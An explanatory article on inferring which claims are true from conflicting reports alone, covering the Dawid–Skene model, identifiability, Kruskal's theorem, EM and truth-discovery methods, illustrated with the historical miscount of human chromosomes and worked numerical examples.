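# Identifying truth from human assertions alone

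## What does it mean to recover truth from reports?

Recovering truth from reports means working out which claims are true, or at least how many are, when the only evidence is what people have said about them. Epidemiologists face a version of this problem when they estimate how common a disease is from tests of unknown accuracy. So do companies that pay crowds of people to label images, since the labels conflict and nobody has an answer key. The problem also arises in training a language model on text, because the data contain only what people wrote about the world. In each case, the question is whether reports alone can determine the answer, however many there are.

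Reports can agree and still be wrong, as they were about the number of chromosomes in a human cell. Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, recounts that the cytologist Theophilus Painter settled on 48 in the early 1920s, although he had counted only 46 in his clearest preparations. Over the next three decades, at least 40 studies by other researchers upheld the figure of 48. Then Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, used cultured cells and a gentler way of spreading the chromosomes, and reported 46 in 261 of the 265 dividing cells they counted. A reader in 1950 who had every paper on the subject but no microscope would have found strong agreement on the wrong number, and more papers of the same kind would only have made that reader more confident in it.

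### Assertion, belief and truth

The papers asserted that humans have 48 chromosomes, but the true number is 46. Scientists' beliefs can differ from both the truth and what they assert. Tjio and Levan mention a group that had studied liver cells from human embryos the previous spring. Its members repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes but believed there were 48, so they suspended the work because they could not find them all, and asserted neither number.

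Tao-Chiuh Hsu, who published a chromosome count of 48 in 1952, made a different kind of error. He apparently reported what he believed, but the belief was mistaken. According to *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*, he found 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 spleen cells and 46 in only 11. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of lying in language models, scores honesty as agreement between a model's statement and its belief, and accuracy as agreement between its belief and the facts, so by its standard Hsu was honest but inaccurate.

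A reader who trusts that a speaker is sincere can infer what she believes from what she asserts. Readers seem to extend this trust, as do some language models. In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models treated the speaker most like one who may assert only what she believes. But sincerity doesn't help the reader judge whether the belief is true, and the text alone doesn't show whether a false assertion is a lie or an honest mistake.

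### Sources, base rates and confusion matrices

To reason about this exactly, we can consider a large collection of claims, each either true or false, and write Y = 1 for a true claim and Y = 0 for a false one. The share of true claims, π = P(Y = 1), is the base rate. The theory doesn't cover subjects where there is no fact to recover. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, note that artistic evaluation, judging the sentiment of a text and even parts of medical diagnosis may have no objective right answer.

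The reader never sees Y, so Y is latent for the reader. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a variable latent for any observer who lacks immediate access to it when making a decision. A latent variable can still be knowable. One of the paper's examples is Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846. The open question is whether reports constrain the truth as tightly as the orbit of Uranus constrained Neptune.

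The reader sees a set of reports. A source may be an author, a document, a paid labeller or a diagnostic test, and X_i = 1 means that source i calls the claim true. Each source has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that it gives each answer for each possible true answer. When there are only two answers, two numbers determine the table: the probability that the source affirms a true claim, P(X_i = 1 | Y = 1), and the probability that it affirms a false one, P(X_i = 1 | Y = 0). The first minus the second is the source's informativeness, δ_i. It equals 1 for a source that never errs, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that always states the opposite of the truth. The matrix includes both lies and mistakes without distinguishing them.

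A further assumption, conditional independence, is that competent sources agree more often than they would by chance only because their reports follow the same facts. Once the truth of a claim is fixed, one source's report carries no information about another's. Forty laboratories that all expect to see 48 chromosomes violate this assumption, and the most damaging violation is an error that every source shares.

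A hidden truth, a base rate, one confusion matrix per source and conditional independence together make up the model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed in the late 1970s, and which Ibrahim and colleagues rank among the most influential in the field. Under it, the probability of any pattern of reports x_1, …, x_n is

P(x_1, …, x_n) = π · ∏ P(x_i | Y = 1) + (1 − π) · ∏ P(x_i | Y = 0),

where each product runs over the sources. Anyone who knew the base rate and the matrices could apply Bayes' rule and compute, for each claim, the probability that it is true given its reports. Individual claims might still remain doubtful, if the sources were few or poor. But the prior difficulty is that nobody hands the reader π or the matrices. These have to come out of the reports as well.

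### Unlimited data and the case of one source

Estimation error, the gap between a sample's result and the long-run figure, shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Suppose a single source calls 40% of claims true in the long run. The observed share will typically be off by about five percentage points in a sample of 100 claims, and by about half a point in a sample of 10,000.

Identifiability concerns the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited reports. As Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, to study it we suppose that we know the distribution of the observed variables exactly, and ask whether we could, in principle, recover the parameters. Two settings of the parameters are observationally equivalent if they give exactly the same distribution of reports. A parameter is identifiable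 if no two settings that differ in its value are observationally equivalent. If a parameter is not identifiable, no estimator is guaranteed to converge on its true value, however many reports we collect.

The failure is easy to show with one source. Let a be the probability that the source affirms a true claim and b the probability that it affirms a false one. Even with unlimited data, we can learn only the share of claims it affirms, πa + (1 − π)b. This share is exactly 40% in every row below.

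| The source | Base rate π | a | b | Claims it affirms | True claims among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 40% | 100% |
| Errs on 30% of claims of either kind | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 40% | 44% |
| Is reluctant to affirm anything | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 40% | 90% |
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% | 50% |

In one of these worlds a quarter of the claims are true, and in another four fifths are. A billion reports from this source would give a reader no reason to prefer any row. The reports don't even narrow down the base rate, π, because a source that affirms claims at random can affirm 40% of them whatever π is.

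A quick first check is to compare the number of observable frequencies with the number of unknowns. Here there are three unknowns but only one observable frequency. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* applies the same check to medical tests that lack a reliable reference test. Three independent tests on one population yield seven free counts for seven unknowns, which makes recovery possible under some conditions. Passing the check does not guarantee recovery, however. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables, which passes because it has 14 parameters and 15 free frequencies. But the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings produce the same distribution.

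Identifiability is always relative to a model. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) stresses that even a randomised experiment identifies an effect only under assumptions about how the data arose. For reports, the most important assumption is conditional independence, so a proof of identifiability that relies on it does not cover sources that copy one another.

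### Strict, generic and partial identifiability

Strict identifiability requires that any two different parameter settings give different distributions of reports. Models with hidden classes never quite achieve it, because of label swapping. For example, if we swap the names "true" and "false" for the source in the table that errs on 30% of claims, the base rate becomes 0.75 and the source affirms 30% of true claims and 70% of false ones, but every report has the same probability as before. Adding sources does not help, since the swap applies to all of them at once. There are r! (r factorial) ways to name r hidden classes, so each distribution of reports corresponds to at least r! parameter settings, or at least two when there are two classes.

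Allman and colleagues treat identifiability up to such renaming as a type of strict identifiability, and consider it largely enough in practice. It is enough for a biologist sorting bacteria into groups that have no names yet, but recovering truth requires knowing which group of claims is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns the source that never errs into one that always inverts the truth, in a world where 60% of claims are true, and every claim it affirms is then false. Reports could therefore sort claims perfectly into two groups and still leave open which group is true. Settling that requires something further, such as the assumption that most sources are right more often than not.

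Even with the names settled, the truth cannot be recovered under some parameter settings. If every source guesses, true and false claims generate identical reports, which are consistent with any base rate. A model is generically identifiable if such exceptions form a set of measure zero, meaning that a setting picked at random has probability zero of being one of them. Statisticians had for decades fitted hidden-class models to yes-or-no data, for instance to identify bacteria, while knowing that the models were not strictly identifiable. Allman and colleagues proved that these models are generically identifiable given enough observed variables, which explains why they had worked well in practice.

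A guarantee that fails only on a measure-zero set of parameters can be less reassuring than it sounds, because real parameters aren't necessarily chosen at random. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models*, study educational tests whose design forces some response probabilities to be equal. That constraint alone puts the parameters in a measure-zero set that the generic theorem doesn't cover. Parameters close to such a set can also cause problems. Lewbel quotes the econometrician Denis Sargan's conjecture that, in finite samples, an almost unidentifiable model is hard to distinguish from an exactly unidentifiable one. A reader whose sources are barely better than guessing would face this difficulty.

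A parameter is partially identified when the data exclude some values but cannot determine its exact value. In the one-source case, the base rate is π = (0.4 − b) / (a − b), and the reports alone exclude no value of π. If the reader also knows that the source errs on at most 10% of true claims and at most 10% of false ones, then π must lie between 0.33 and 0.44. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applies this reasoning to early COVID-19, when the accuracy of the tests was unknown and the people tested were far from a random sample. Limits on both yield limits on the share infected. The limit on a source's error rate cannot come from its own reports, so someone must have checked them against the facts or be willing to assume the limit.

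### Why the question arises for models trained on text

Training scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next word of documents. Given the start of a sentence about the number of human chromosomes, a perfect predictor expects 48 if the sentence comes from a 1950 textbook and 46 if it comes from a 1970 one. Both are correct predictions of what someone asserted, and neither requires the model to represent how many chromosomes humans have. If two accounts of the world assign the same probability to every text, the training score cannot favour the true one. Training may still reward tracking truth to some extent. In a collection of annotated news articles, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found that two events mentioned in the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as independence would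 predict, so a model that spots one falsehood can better anticipate the next. But in the toy model they built on this pattern, "truth" is whatever attribute appears most often with a subject in the training data, and for human chromosomes before 1956 that was 48. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a system, the Scientist AI, on records of the form "someone claimed x" and having it infer x as a hidden variable. This can succeed only to the extent that the records and anything else the system is given determine x.

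## How many independent sources does it take?

For claims that are either true or false, three sources are enough, provided that they err independently and none of them merely guesses. Their pattern of agreement then determines the share of claims that are true and each source's error rates, except that swapping the labels "true" and "false" would fit the reports equally well. One or two sources can't determine the share of true claims, however many claims they report on. Questions with more possible answers can require more sources, and too little data can prevent us from recovering these rates even when it is possible in principle.

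### The Dawid–Skene model and its algorithm

Doctors who take the same patient's history can record different answers, and often nobody can find out which is correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway, for questions with any number of possible answers.

The Dawid–Skene model is a latent class model, which sorts people or objects into hidden groups. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) points out that analysts usually choose the number of groups that best fits the data, whereas the Dawid–Skene model must have as many groups as there are possible answers. Otherwise, nobody could read a source's confusion matrix as a table of right and wrong answers.

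To estimate the unknowns, Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess about which claims are true, typically the majority vote, estimates the base rate and error rates from that guess, and then alternates two steps:

1. Expectation: take the current rates as correct, and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each claim is true given its reports.
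2. Maximisation: take those probabilities as correct, and re-estimate the rates. The new base rate is the average of the probabilities. The new P(X_i = 1 | Y = 1) is the share of their total that falls on claims source i affirmed, and P(X_i = 1 | Y = 0) comes from the probabilities of falsehood in the same way.

Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". Each round makes the observed reports at least as probable as they were under the previous estimates. But the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Ibrahim and Fu (2021) recount in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that nobody in 1979 understood whether the model was identifiable, meaning whether there was a unique answer to find, or where the algorithm would converge. If many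 settings fit the reports equally well, EM still returns one of them, and the starting guess determines which.

### Why two sources are not enough

With n yes-or-no sources, the unknowns are the base rate and two probabilities per source, or 2n + 1 in total. The reader can observe how often each of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers occurs. These frequencies add up to one, so 2ⁿ − 1 of them are free.

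| Sources | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Suppose source 1 affirms 34% of claims, source 2 affirms 38%, and 23% of claims are affirmed by both. These three figures are all that two sources can reveal, and each of the following worlds produces them exactly (the table rounds to two decimals).

| World | Base rate π | Source 1 affirms true / false claims | Source 2 affirms true / false claims |
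|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources err | 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| Source 1 never errs | 0.34 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.23 |
| Source 2 never errs | 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

The two sources disagree on 26% of claims, and the reader can attribute all of that disagreement to errors by either one. Medical researchers have had the same problem. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains that comparing two fallible observers gives an index of agreement but not their misclassification probabilities, and that the index changes with how common the condition is. The paper recommends using three or more independent observers, and gives the example of three radiologists who evaluated the same patients.

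Two sources are too few even when they have more answers to choose from. Allman and colleagues cite the mathematician Joseph Kruskal's observation that a two-way table of answers never has a unique explanation when there are two or more hidden classes.

### Solving the three-source case

Three sources pass the counting check, and for yes-or-no claims we can find the solution directly. Write μ_i for the share of claims that source i affirms. Its report then splits into a part that follows the truth and a part that is its own noise:

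X_i − μ_i = δ_i (Y − π) + ε_i.

The noise ε_i averages zero among true claims and zero among false ones. Under conditional independence, the noise drops out when we multiply the deviations of different sources and take the average. For a pair of sources, this average is their covariance:

Cov(X_i, X_j) = π(1 − π) δ_i δ_j.

Here π(1 − π) is the variance of Y. For all three sources together, the average is the third central moment:

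m = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) δ_1 δ_2 δ_3.

The new factor, 1 − 2π, is positive if true claims are the minority and negative if they are the majority. If we square m and divide by the product of the three covariances, every δ cancels:

R = m² / [Cov(X_1, X_2) · Cov(X_1, X_3) · Cov(X_2, X_3)] = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)).

Since (1 − 2π)² = 1 − 4π(1 − π), it follows that π(1 − π) = 1/(R + 4). This is a quadratic equation in π, whose two roots add up to one. The informativeness of source 1 then comes from

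δ_1² = Cov(X_1, X_2) · Cov(X_1, X_3) / [π(1 − π) · Cov(X_2, X_3)],

and the other two from the same formula with the sources exchanged. Finally, source i affirms a true claim with probability μ_i + (1 − π)δ_i and a false one with probability μ_i − πδ_i.

For example, we can add a third source to the first world in the table above, one that affirms 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The base rate is 0.3 and the values of δ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. A reader who doesn't know these numbers sees only how often each pattern of answers occurs, which is shown in the middle column below.

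| Sources that affirm the claim | Share of all claims | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 15.4% | 0.98 |
| 1 and 2 | 7.6% | 0.85 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.9% | 0.77 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.2% | 0.40 |
| 1 only | 6.1% | 0.27 |
| 2 only | 10.8% | 0.07 |
| 3 only | 10.5% | 0.04 |
| None | 40.5% | 0.004 |

These shares give covariances of 0.1008 for sources 1 and 2, 0.084 for sources 1 and 3, and 0.063 for sources 2 and 3. The third moment is 0.02016. The ratio R is therefore 0.762, so π(1 − π) = 0.21 and the base rate is either 0.3 or 0.7. With a base rate of 0.3, the values of δ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. With a base rate of 0.7, they are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5, which means all three sources are more likely to affirm a false claim than a true one. Only these two solutions fit, and they differ only in that the labels "true" and "false" are swapped.

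Applying Bayes' rule to the first solution gives the probabilities in the right-hand column. When sources 2 and 3 affirm a claim and source 1 denies it, the claim is probably false despite the majority, because source 1 is more reliable than the other two. Even after recovering every error rate exactly, a reader who follows these probabilities misjudges 7.1% of claims, compared with 8.0% for a majority vote and 10% for source 1 alone.

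EM approaches the same solution gradually. It starts from the majority vote, which gives every claim that only sources 2 and 3 affirm a probability of 1 of being true. The next expectation step lowers that probability to 0.64, the one after it to 0.56, and later steps bring it closer to 0.40.

The calculation fails if any δ is zero, or if the claims are all true or all false. If source 3 guesses, for example, m and source 3's covariances with the others are all zero, so the reader effectively has only two sources. These exceptions have measure zero, so the model is generically identifiable. However, fitting the model to three sources uses all seven frequencies, which leaves almost nothing to test conditional independence with. A fourth source adds eight frequencies and only two unknowns, so the reader could then detect some violations.

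### More than two kinds of claim

Many questions have more than two possible answers, and even yes-or-no claims can fall into more than two classes. If sources do worse on hard claims than on easy ones, for example, there are four classes: true and easy, true and hard, false and easy, and false and hard.

Kruskal's theorem covers the general case of r hidden classes and three views. Each view has a matrix with one row per class, which lists the probability of each answer for claims in that class. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

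I_1 + I_2 + I_3 ≥ 2r + 2,

and every class contains some of the claims, then the distribution of reports determines the size of each class and all three matrices, up to label swapping.

With two classes, the ranks must add up to at least 6. A yes-or-no source has Kruskal rank 2 if its two rows differ, that is, if δ is not zero, and rank 1 if it guesses. Three informative sources add up to 6, and replacing one with a guesser lowers the total to 5, which agrees with the calculation above. If the sources can name any of the r classes, and no matrix has a row that is a weighted sum of its other rows, the ranks add up to 3r. Three such sources are therefore enough for any r of at least 2.

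Yes-or-no sources are harder to use when there are many classes, because each has a rank of at most 2. Three of them total at most 6, and three classes already require 8. Allman and colleagues solve this by combining sources into groups and treating each group as a single view. A group of k yes-or-no sources has 2ᵏ possible joint answers. Once 2ᵏ is at least r, the group has rank r for almost all parameter values. Two such groups and one leftover source then give r + r + 2, exactly the total Kruskal's theorem requires. Hence 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no sources suffice, where ⌈log₂ r⌉ is the base-2 logarithm of r rounded up. That makes three sources for two classes, five for three or four classes, and 21 for a thousand. An earlier proof by other mathematicians required a number of sources that grew in proportion to r log r. Allman and colleagues also show that no method can work with fewer than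 about log₂ r sources, so their bound grows at the slowest possible rate.

This result applies only if the reader knows r in advance. It still holds if the reader fixes the class sizes beforehand, for instance by assuming that half of all claims are true, even though this confines the parameters to a measure-zero set.

Leo Goodman's model of three classes and four yes-or-no sources passes the parameter count but is not identifiable. It falls just short of the requirement because the best grouping pairs two sources and leaves the other two single, for a total of 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 when 8 is necessary. Its distributions also fill only 13 dimensions, although there are 15 free frequencies. If we arrange the 16 pattern frequencies in a 4 × 4 table, with the joint answers of sources 1 and 2 as rows and those of sources 3 and 4 as columns, each class contributes a table of rank one. Three classes therefore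 give a table of rank at most three, so its determinant must be zero. Pairing source 1 with source 3 or source 4 instead gives two more such equations, but any two of the three imply the third. That leaves two independent constraints, and 15 − 2 = 13. A fifth source raises the total to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which meets the requirement.

A single source can be enough when claims come in a sequence and the truth of each depends on the truth of the one before, a structure statisticians call a hidden Markov model. The source's reports on the previous and next claims then serve as two further views of the claim between them. For two hidden states, the theorem of Allman and colleagues implies that the distribution of three consecutive reports generically identifies the model's parameters. Each report must depend only on the truth of its own claim, which excludes a source that repeats its earlier mistakes.

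### When pairs of sources are enough

The third moment is hard to estimate from limited data, so researchers have looked for conditions under which pairwise comparisons are enough. For yes-or-no claims, pairwise comparisons give one equation too few, even with three or more sources. The covariances determine the product of δ_i and √(π(1 − π)) for each source, but not the two factors separately. A more extreme base rate with better sources would give the same covariances.

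An assumption about the errors can supply the missing equation. In the one-coin model, each source has a single probability p_i of being right, whether the claim is true or false. If three such sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, sources 1 and 3 on 66%, and sources 2 and 3 on 62%. Subtracting one half from each agreement rate and halving the result gives 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. Each of these numbers is the product of two sources' margins over chance, so source 1's margin is √(0.12 × 0.08 / 0.06) = 0.4, and its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use this formula as the first stage of an algorithm for the one-coin model in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* (2016). The method still requires three sources, and it gives the wrong accuracy for any source that is more inclined to affirm claims than to deny them.

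Reliable sources can determine the base rate without that assumption, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. In the worked example, if the sources do better than chance, a base rate below 0.24 would require source 1 to affirm more than 100% of true claims, and a base rate above 0.46 would require it to affirm less than 0% of false ones. Pairwise comparisons therefore limit the base rate to between 0.24 and 0.46. This range shrinks to a single value if some source never affirms a false claim and some source, perhaps the same one, never denies a true claim.

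*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) presents a general method that relies on near-perfect sources. It estimates one source's confusion matrix from that source's answers on the items that another source assigned to a given class. If the other source is a specialist, meaning that it almost never puts an outside item in the class, those answers directly show the first source's response probabilities for the class. If the other source is less reliable, the items come from several classes and the answers are a blend. The algorithm searches for the most extreme sets of answers, which are the unblended ones. One well-trained source whose items overlap with everyone else's can serve as the specialist for every class, and the reader does not have to know which source it is. The specialists may make some mistakes, but these cause a corresponding error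 in the estimates.

In a further theorem they replace the specialists with a looser condition, which requires only that the sources' strengths be spread widely enough over the classes. But two separate groups of sources must each satisfy it, and Ibrahim and Fu call such requirements restrictive. Their own method first fills in the comparisons missing from the data, including a hypothetical comparison of each source with an independent copy of itself, and then requires only one sufficiently varied set of sources. For yes-or-no claims the looser condition is no easier to meet, because with two classes it is mathematically equivalent to having an exact specialist in each.

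### What limited data cost

In the worked example with three sources, the estimated base rate will typically be off by about 0.09 after 100 claims, 0.03 after 1,000 and 0.01 after 10,000. A reader who could see which claims were true would need about a quarter as many for the same precision. The sources in that example are good. If the base rate is still 0.3 but each source affirms 55% of true claims and 45% of false ones, every δ is 0.1 and the third moment is 0.000084. It takes roughly 2.2 million claims before the typical error in estimating that moment is as small as the moment itself, compared with about 14,000 for a covariance. A model can therefore satisfy Kruskal's condition and still be useless for any collection of claims that a reader is likely to have.

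Small samples also distort EM's estimates. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper, and they consider such values usually implausible. Their software therefore adds a weak prior belief that a rater is right 60% of the time, equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings for each row of a confusion matrix.

Zhang and colleagues begin with a spectral method to keep EM away from bad local optima. The method divides the sources into three groups, averages the answers within each, and computes the second and third moments of those averages. With more than two classes, the third moments form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, which the algorithm breaks down into one component per class. These components give each group's average confusion matrix, which the algorithm uses to work out each source's matrix. EM then starts from these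 estimates.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough sources and enough claims, a single round of EM after this start gets every claim right with high probability. Individual sources may guess, but each group's average matrix must be non-singular, and its average answer must favour the correct class. The number of claims required by the proof grows as the thirteenth power of 1/σ, where σ measures how well the groups distinguish the classes, so halving σ multiplies it by about 8,000. Zhang and colleagues say that this requirement might be improvable, so the proof does not show that weak sources really need this many claims.

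A lower limit on the number of sources applies to every possible method. It depends on D, the average information that a source's answer carries about a claim's class (formally, a Kullback–Leibler divergence). With 1/(4D) sources or fewer, any method can misjudge a fixed share of the claims, even if it starts with the sources' correct error rates. For yes-or-no sources that are right 55% of the time, D is about 0.02, so 12 sources are too few. At 51% accuracy, even 312 are too few.

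Missing answers increase the data needed in two ways. They reduce the information per source, so if each of the 55% sources responds to only a fifth of the claims, the limit rises from 12 to 62. They also reduce the number of claims that sources have in common. If the sources choose their claims independently, two of them share 4% of the claims and three share 0.8%. Out of 10,000 claims, that leaves 400 for estimating a covariance and 80 for a third moment.

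The starting point matters more on some datasets than on others. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 100 workers with accuracies between 30% and 90% judged 1,000 yes-or-no items. When each worker judged a fifth of the items, EM with the spectral start was wrong on 7.64% of them, EM started from the majority vote on 7.65%, and the majority vote itself on 18.85%. But in tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, where the sources were machine classifiers, EM's accuracy depended heavily on the start when answers were missing. On Adult, a two-class dataset, EM started from the majority vote had an error rate of 15.8% with complete answers and 75.2% when each classifier answered with probability one half, although the majority vote itself was wrong on only 16.2%. EM started from their pairwise method had an error rate of 16.3%. On Nursery, a four-class dataset, with half the answers missing, EM had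 an error rate of 37.2% from the spectral start and 4.4% from the pairwise start.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on five sets of answers from paid crowd workers, where they could check the results against correct labels.

| Task | Answers per item | Error of majority vote | Error of EM with spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1% | 10.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
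| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6% | 16.9% |
| Relevance of web pages | 5.8 | 26.9% | 15.9% |
| Quality of documents (TREC) | 4.6 | 34.9% | 29.8% |

Estimating the workers' error rates helped on every task, most of all on the bird task, where each item had 39 answers. The TREC documents, with fewer than five answers each, remained hard to judge. Ibrahim and colleagues report in a later survey that, under the Dawid–Skene model with known error rates, the chance of misjudging an item falls exponentially as sources are added.

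## Why must truth-discovery methods assume that most sources are right?

Truth-discovery methods infer facts from conflicting claims, but the claims alone cannot show whether sources tend to agree on the truth or on its opposite. The methods therefore have to assume one or the other. Most assume that sources are right more often than wrong or, when a question has many possible answers, that sources give the true answer more often than any single wrong one. If the assumption is false, the methods can rank the best sources last and assign near-certainty to wrong answers.

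### Mirror-image worlds

The worked example with three sources had two solutions. In one, 30% of claims are true and the sources are informative. In the other, 70% are true and every source leans towards falsehood. A reader who picks the right solution misjudges 7.1% of claims, and a reader who picks the wrong one misjudges the other 92.9%.

To choose, the reader might assume that most sources have positive informativeness, that their average informativeness is positive, or that one particular source is informative. The table shows whether each assumption leads to the right solution in four possible worlds.

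| True values of δ_1, δ_2, δ_3 | Most are positive | The average is positive | Source 1 is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.8, −0.3, −0.2 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 0.8, −0.6, −0.5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| −0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | Right | Right | Wrong |

No rule can identify the true claims in every case. Suppose only source 1 is honest and 30% of claims are true. The reports then have the same distribution as in a world where only source 1 is inverted and 70% of claims are true, so any rule for interpreting them fails in one of the two worlds. If source 1 is the honest one, a majority vote is wrong on 65% of claims. A reader who recovers every error rate exactly, but then assumes that most sources are usually right, is wrong on 92.9%. This reader does worse than the majority vote because they use all the information in the reports but interpret it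 backwards.

A prior on reliability is a softer version of the same assumption. Both solutions explain the reports equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior. Suppose the prior gives each source, independently, a 60% chance of being informative and a 40% chance of being inverted, and is otherwise symmetric. If three sources are either all informative or all inverted, the odds that they are informative are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, however many claims they make. With ten such sources the odds rise to 58 to 1, but only because the prior treats the sources as independent. That confidence would be unjustified if all ten sources had learned from the same bad textbook.

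Knowing the base rate can also settle the choice. If the reader knows that fewer than half of all claims are true, only the solution in which 30% of claims are true remains. This fails when exactly half of all claims are true, because both solutions then have the same base rate.

Adversaries who coordinate their answers are harder to handle because their errors are not independent. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) assume that honest labellers follow the Dawid–Skene model, and that adversaries see the items but not the honest labellers' answers. The rates at which honest labellers agree with everyone else then follow a regular pattern, which an algorithm can use to split the labellers into two groups. For yes-or-no questions, this requires at least five honest labellers, but in principle the adversaries can far outnumber them. Deciding which group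 is honest still requires either one already trusted labeller or the assumption that more than half of the labellers are honest.

### Weighting sources and scoring facts

Much of truth discovery deals with claims from the web, where a question can have many competing answers. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a Google search for the height of Mount Everest, where the top results give 29,035 feet more often than the correct 29,029. A majority vote would pick the wrong height, but a method that gave more weight to reliable sources might pick the right one. Truth-discovery algorithms usually start by weighting all sources equally. They then alternate between scoring each answer by the weight of the sources that give it and re-weighting each source by the scores of its answers.

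Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
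| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

We can apply a rule from Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. It supposes that each question has one true answer and n false ones, and that a source which errs is equally likely to give any of the false ones. A source with accuracy A has weight ln(nA / (1 − A)). The rule then repeats two steps:

1. Add up the weights of the sources behind each answer. The answer's probability is proportional to e raised to that total.
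2. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers.

Let n be 10, and let every source start with an accuracy of 0.8. An answer that two sources give then has a probability of 0.97, and the third source's answer has a probability of 0.02. The three different answers about Gandhi get 0.31 each. Source 1 shares only two of its answers with another source, so its accuracy falls to 0.39. Sources 2 and 3 share four each, so their accuracies fall only to 0.70. Further rounds bring the three accuracies to 0.25, 0.71 and 0.71. Kenya ends with a probability of 0.71 and Hawaii with 0.22.

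In Li and colleagues' table, truth discovery instead selects all of source 2's answers, including Hawaii and Porbandar. But no algorithm that starts with equal weights and uses only the pattern of agreement could produce this result. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other three times, and each agrees with source 1 once, source 2 about Washington and source 3 about Obama. If we swap sources 2 and 3, and also swap Washington and Obama, the pattern stays the same, so an algorithm that selects Virginia for Washington must select Kenya rather than Hawaii for Obama.

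One verified answer breaks the tie. If we fix Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and run the same rule again, source 2 has an accuracy of 0.87 after one round and source 3 has 0.54. Porbandar's probability rises to 0.74 in the next round and then approaches 1.

The starting accuracy makes this rule favour the majority. At 0.8, each source that gives an answer multiplies that answer's odds by 40 relative to an answer that nobody gives. If the starting accuracy were 0.05, each supporter would roughly halve those odds, and the first round would favour the least popular answers. For yes-or-no claims, the starting point determines which of the mirror-image worlds the method reaches. In the three-source example, EM reaches a base rate of 0.7 instead of 0.3 if it starts from the opposite of the majority vote.

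"Most sources are right" is a stronger assumption than some questions require. This rule gives a source positive weight whenever its error rate is below n/(n + 1), where n is the number of possible false answers. With ten possible false answers, voting can still find the truth when sources are wrong up to 91% of the time, provided there are enough sources and their mistakes are spread across the false answers. If everyone who errs gives the same false answer, n is effectively 1 and the limit drops to 50%. Some real tasks are difficult even when mistakes are spread out. Li and colleagues cite an information-extraction task in which 62% of the true answers were each found by only one or two of 18 systems.

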